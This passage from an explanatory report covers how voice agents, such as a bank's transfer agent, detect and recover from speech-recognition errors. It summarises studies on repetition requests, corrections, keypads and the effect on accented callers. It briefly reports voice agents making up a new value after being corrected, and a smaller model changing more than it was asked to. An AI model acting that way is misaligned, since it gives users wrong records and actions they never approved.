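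4. A small network learns to predict these labels from the recogniser's internal states and probabilities for the distant recording alone.

For each token, the network estimates the probability e of a fixable error, the probability d that such an error consists of missing words, and the number ℓ of words missing. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is

$$m = e\,[(1-d) + d\,\ell]$$

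A word's score is the highest m among its tokens. To turn these scores into a stretch of speech to ask about, PARDON keeps a running total:

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + m_k - c_R)$$

Here c_R is the penalty for repeating one word, and c_I is the penalty for an interruption. Once the total has fallen c_I below its peak, PARDON asks about the words from the start of the rise up to the peak.

Suppose the recogniser transcribes a request as "Send fifty thousand to my brother today", with c_R at 0.1 and c_I at 0.3. The score is 0.6 for "fifty", 0.3 for "thousand" and 0.02 for every other word. The total climbs to 0.5 and then 0.7, and falls by 0.08 with each later word. At "today" it is 0.32 below its peak, so PARDON asks the speaker to repeat what she said between "Send" and "to my". A language model then uses her answer to replace "fifty thousand", the only words it can change.

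Parashar and colleagues tested PARDON on two collections of meetings and two of dinner parties. The table shows the share of fixable errors PARDON found when 70% of the tokens it flagged were real errors.

| Dataset | Setting | PARDON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 | Meetings | 39.4% | 25.9% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| DiPCo | Dinner parties | 10.0% | 11.0% |

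On NOTSOFAR-1, PARDON found 52% more errors than the best alternative but still missed about 60% of the errors. Its poor result on DiPCo is probably due to DiPCo's training set being only 0.7 hours long, since a version trained on CHiME-6 found 24.4% of the errors on DiPCo.

In tests with simulated repetitions, asking the speaker to repeat words cut word errors by up to 24%. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, the cut was 23% when a synthetic voice supplied the repetitions and 16% when they came from the recording made by the speaker's own close microphone. A 16% cut would lower a word error rate of 30% to about 25%. Achieving it took roughly five interruptions a minute, which would be too many for a meeting, though a short payment request might need only one. Nobody in these tests repeated anything, so the results don't show how well real second attempts work.

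### When the accent is still there

Repeating a word helps most when the cause of the error is temporary, as a crackle on the line may be. If the recogniser mistook "fifteen" for "fifty" because of the customer's accent, it may well make the same mistake again.

Asking the user again can make the agent more confident in its mistake. Suppose the user says "fifteen" twice, and both times the recogniser gives "fifty" a probability of 0.8 and "fifteen" 0.2. An agent that treats the two hearings as independent evidence multiplies the 4 to 1 odds from each to get 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure of the wrong amount.

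PARDON should rarely ask for repetitions that won't help, because its training doesn't count an error as fixable if it also occurs in the close recording. But this means the bank can't use PARDON's score to decide whether to act, since a low score can mean either that the word is right or that repeating it won't help. Parashar and colleagues also trained versions of PARDON with synthetic speech in place of the close recordings. A synthetic voice lacks the speaker's accent, so these versions could learn to request repetitions that fail. Parashar and colleagues warn that people with under-represented accents may be interrupted more often, but they did not measure this.

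Asking a different question may work when asking the user to repeat themselves doesn't. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first tries to identify the cause of an error. If the sound was poor, it asks the user to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the recogniser couldn't process the word or accent, it asks what the user meant or has them spell the word. When both problems seem to be present, it treats the word as unfamiliar, because repeating an unfamiliar word wouldn't help.

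The system found 39% of the misrecognised words in accented English, compared with 13% for an entropy score with the same rate of false alarms. It would never ask the user about the 61% it missed. In a sample of 141 rounds of clarification, a language model judged only about 60% of the questions both natural and effective.

Peng and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of questions, with a language model playing the user and a synthetic voice speaking the replies.

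| Recordings | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Financial speech with added noise | 17.57% | 12.12% |
| Indian English, replies in one clear standard voice | 6.08% | 4.72% |
| Indian English, replies in the speaker's own accent | 6.08% | 5.15% |

When the replies kept the speaker's accent, asking again still helped, but the improvement was about a third smaller. A bank that tested its agent with standard synthetic replies would therefore overestimate how well the agent recovers from mistakes with callers who have an accent.

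### Whether the agent understands the correction

Callers sometimes answer with a correction, such as "No, one-five, not five-zero", instead of repeating a word, and the agent has to work out which part of the request this changes. In *Interactive ASR*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that handles such corrections. If the system has written "Night" for a name and the user says the name starts with a K, a language model finds the word, works out the intended spelling and replaces only that word.

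In the test, the same language model also simulated the user. It compared each transcript with the correct one and wrote a correction, which was then read aloud in a clone of the original speaker's voice. The table shows the share of sentences whose meaning was still wrong.

| Corrections given | English | Mandarin | Mandarin mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 15.6% | 26.9% |
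| One | 6.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Two | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Up to ten | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

One correction fixed 70% of the wrong sentences in mixed speech, more than in either language alone. This is encouraging for the bank's Hinglish callers, although Hindi and English may mix differently from the languages tested. The few errors left after ten rounds remained mostly because the recogniser kept mistranscribing the corrections.

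These figures are close to a best case. The simulated user had the correct transcript, noticed every error that mattered and never lost patience, and the test stopped as soon as the sentence was right. The system could also treat every reply as a correction, whereas a bank's agent has to decide whether "fifteen thousand" corrects the last transfer or requests another one.

In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to six sets of recordings and judged meaning more strictly. One correction repaired 64% of the wrong sentences in one set of mixed Mandarin and English, but only 45% in another of spontaneous conversation. The bank's calls are probably more like the spontaneous conversation.

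Jiang and colleagues also tried a smaller language model. It still corrected errors in meaning, but on some recordings the word error rate rose with further corrections, which they attribute partly to the model changing more than it was asked to. At the bank, such a model might fix the amount but change the payee. The agent should therefore read back the whole transfer after a correction, not just the corrected part.

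### From the corrected words to the action

The transfer can still be wrong when the transcript is correct, because the agent might have sent the money already or might call the payment tool with the old amount. The scoring scheme that Ivry and colleagues propose is part of TRACE, a procedure that checks the whole sequence. The tester defines the task and its forbidden actions, chooses a recording, makes a copy with a controlled fault, runs the same agent on both and compares the effects.

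In their example of the parcel for fifteen Oak Street, the copy has silence in place of "fifteen", so the agent can't know the number without asking. Here are their hypothetical results for ten recordings.

| Result | Original recordings | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal of one active order for the right address | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Broke a rule on the way | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
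| Reached the goal without breaking a rule | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Completed a recovery, out of those attempted | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra user turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the number removed, the agent asked for it in eight of the ten conversations, and two of those eight users refused to go on. In the other two conversations, the agent guessed correctly without asking. Someone who checked only the final orders would report 80% success without knowing that two of the correct orders were guesses.

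The recovery rate can also mislead because it leaves out conversations in which nobody tried to fix anything. An agent that asks only when the answer is easy to obtain can therefore score higher than one that also asks in hard cases. In addition, the user's reply in this example arrives without any added fault, but a bad phone line would probably distort the reply too.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measures whether an agent records the right value. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent phones a customer to fill in details missing from a record, such as a name, date or phone number. The agent can submit the record only once, and a program checks every character. The simulated customer spells accurately when asked and corrects any mistake the agent reads back. An agent that did the same tasks in text passed all 200.

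The voice agents did far worse.

| Agent | First version wrong | Wrong versions the agent checked | Checked errors that ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, set to reason at length | 69% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 37% |
| Grok Voice | 42% | 94% | 24% |

The agents checked and corrected only about 18% to 24% of their initial errors (the product of the last two columns). Grok checked almost everything, whether right or wrong, but most of its errors remained. Even after the customer corrected them, the agents often kept the wrong value or made up a new one.

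Across all the agents, 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers were recorded correctly in all three kinds of call (quiet, noisy and interrupted), but only 2% of medicines were. Amounts of money were not tested. They may be closer to dates and phone numbers than to medicines, since they use a small set of number words.

When the prompt gave the agents detailed instructions to have values spelled or read back, correct them and get confirmation before submitting, success in ordinary calls rose by 15 to 37 percentage points. Each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. The agents still got only 37% to 54% of the tasks right in all three kinds of call.

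The agents also didn't check more often with the voices they understood worst, though they did when a value was hard or unfamiliar. Success differed by 15 to 28 points between an agent's best and worst voice, out of five synthetic ones, although chance may explain part of these gaps. A bank therefore can't assume that its agent will check more often with callers it tends to misunderstand.

When a caller says no, the agent knows its reading is wrong and can avoid a wrong transfer even if it can't find the right reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 transfers with 50 misreadings, if callers object to 45 and the agent corrects only 27% of those, 33 remain uncorrected. If the agent sends these anyway, 38 transfers go wrong, including the 5 that callers didn't object to, and confirming everything costs 4,800, hardly less than acting at once. If it instead keeps the money until the caller accepts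 a new reading, and hands the 33 failures to a clerk at a cost of 5 each, the total is about 1,665, leaving aside a few extra questions. This works only if callers also object when the second reading is wrong.

### Spelling, keypads and screens

When an agent keeps misunderstanding speech, it can ask for the same information in another form, such as spelled aloud. Ray and Barres report on 347 values that agents first got wrong. The agents ended up with the right value 35% of the time when they both read back what they had heard and asked for a spelling, 26% when they only read it back, 24% when they only asked for a spelling, and 10% when they did neither. The agents chose what to do in each case, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the values were to get right.

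Spelling still requires the recogniser to identify the names of the letters. But ordinary variations in how people spell aloud may not matter much. Callers in some of the tests said "zed" for Z, grouped digits differently or restarted halfway through, and none of these had a detectable effect on success.

A phone keypad avoids speech recognition. If the customer types 15000, the agent can't mishear it as 50,000 because of her accent, though she can still press a wrong key or add a zero. A keypad suits amounts and account numbers better than names, but if she has two brothers on her list of payees, the agent could offer them as options one and two.

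On a screen, the customer can see "₹50,000" and her brother's full name at once, and can correct either by touch. Jiang and colleagues describe older systems that let users pick the right words from a list or edit a transcript by hand. Wang and colleagues object that this interrupts hands-free use. Correcting on a screen also excludes callers who are driving or can't see the screen well, so the bank would still need a spoken option or a clerk for them.

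### What repeated misunderstanding does to callers

Tests with simulated callers leave out what people do when a system keeps misunderstanding them. The survey for *This Wasn't Made for Me* found that most users repeated themselves, but 49.8% also said they had stopped using the technology to cope with failures. The figure was 36% on the Gulf Coast and 80% among the mostly Native American participants in Tucson. At the three sites that offered the option, 69% had finished a task manually.

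At the same three sites, 73% of participants also spoke louder, 71% slowed down, 67% enunciated more and 60% changed their words. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri when she wanted a quick result. The sample was not random, and the questions covered people's experience in general, so these figures don't measure how often someone gives up during a single call.

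Many participants knew the technology had not been designed for people like them but still blamed themselves. One said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A bank that counted only corrected transfers would miss this harm.

In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) gave a Google Home speaker to 30 Black adults aged 50 or over, from lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit, and had them ask it about their health. The speaker sometimes cut people off. One participant told it she was a borderline diabetic and tried to ask for information on prevention, but it answered before she reached that part and gave only general information.

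Participants repeated themselves, spoke louder, pronounced words with exaggerated care or reworded their questions. Some gave up on a question and asked about something else. An agent that looked only at its log might infer from the new question that it had answered the first. At the bank, a customer who drops a transfer and asks for her balance may also have given up.

Several participants compared the experience to the code-switching they do in daily life, when they move from African American English to a more standard variety. Some had to plan their questions in advance, and one said she would need to write hers down, which defeats the purpose of a device meant for quick spoken questions.

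Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of these failures better than age does. Their study had no comparison group, and about half of the participants had never used a voice assistant, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of inexperience. The sessions also took place in 2020 and 2021, and today's agents handle free conversation much better and may not need a wake phrase or exact wording. But the later survey suggests that people still change their speech to be understood.

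Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, argue that a company makes a policy choice when it expects people with accents to adapt to its system, or when the system falls back to English because it doesn't support their way of speaking. If the bank's customer drops her Hindi and repeats the whole request slowly in English, the agent may get the amount right on the second try, and the log would record a successful correction even though she made most of the adjustment.

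Success rates can also look better when they exclude people who abandon the conversation. Suppose the agent misreads 100 requests and asks about each one. If 40 callers hang up and the agent corrects 45 of the remaining 60 requests, its success rate is 75% among callers who stayed but 45% across all 100 requests. Ivry and colleagues therefore include abandoned and timed-out conversations when they compare agents.
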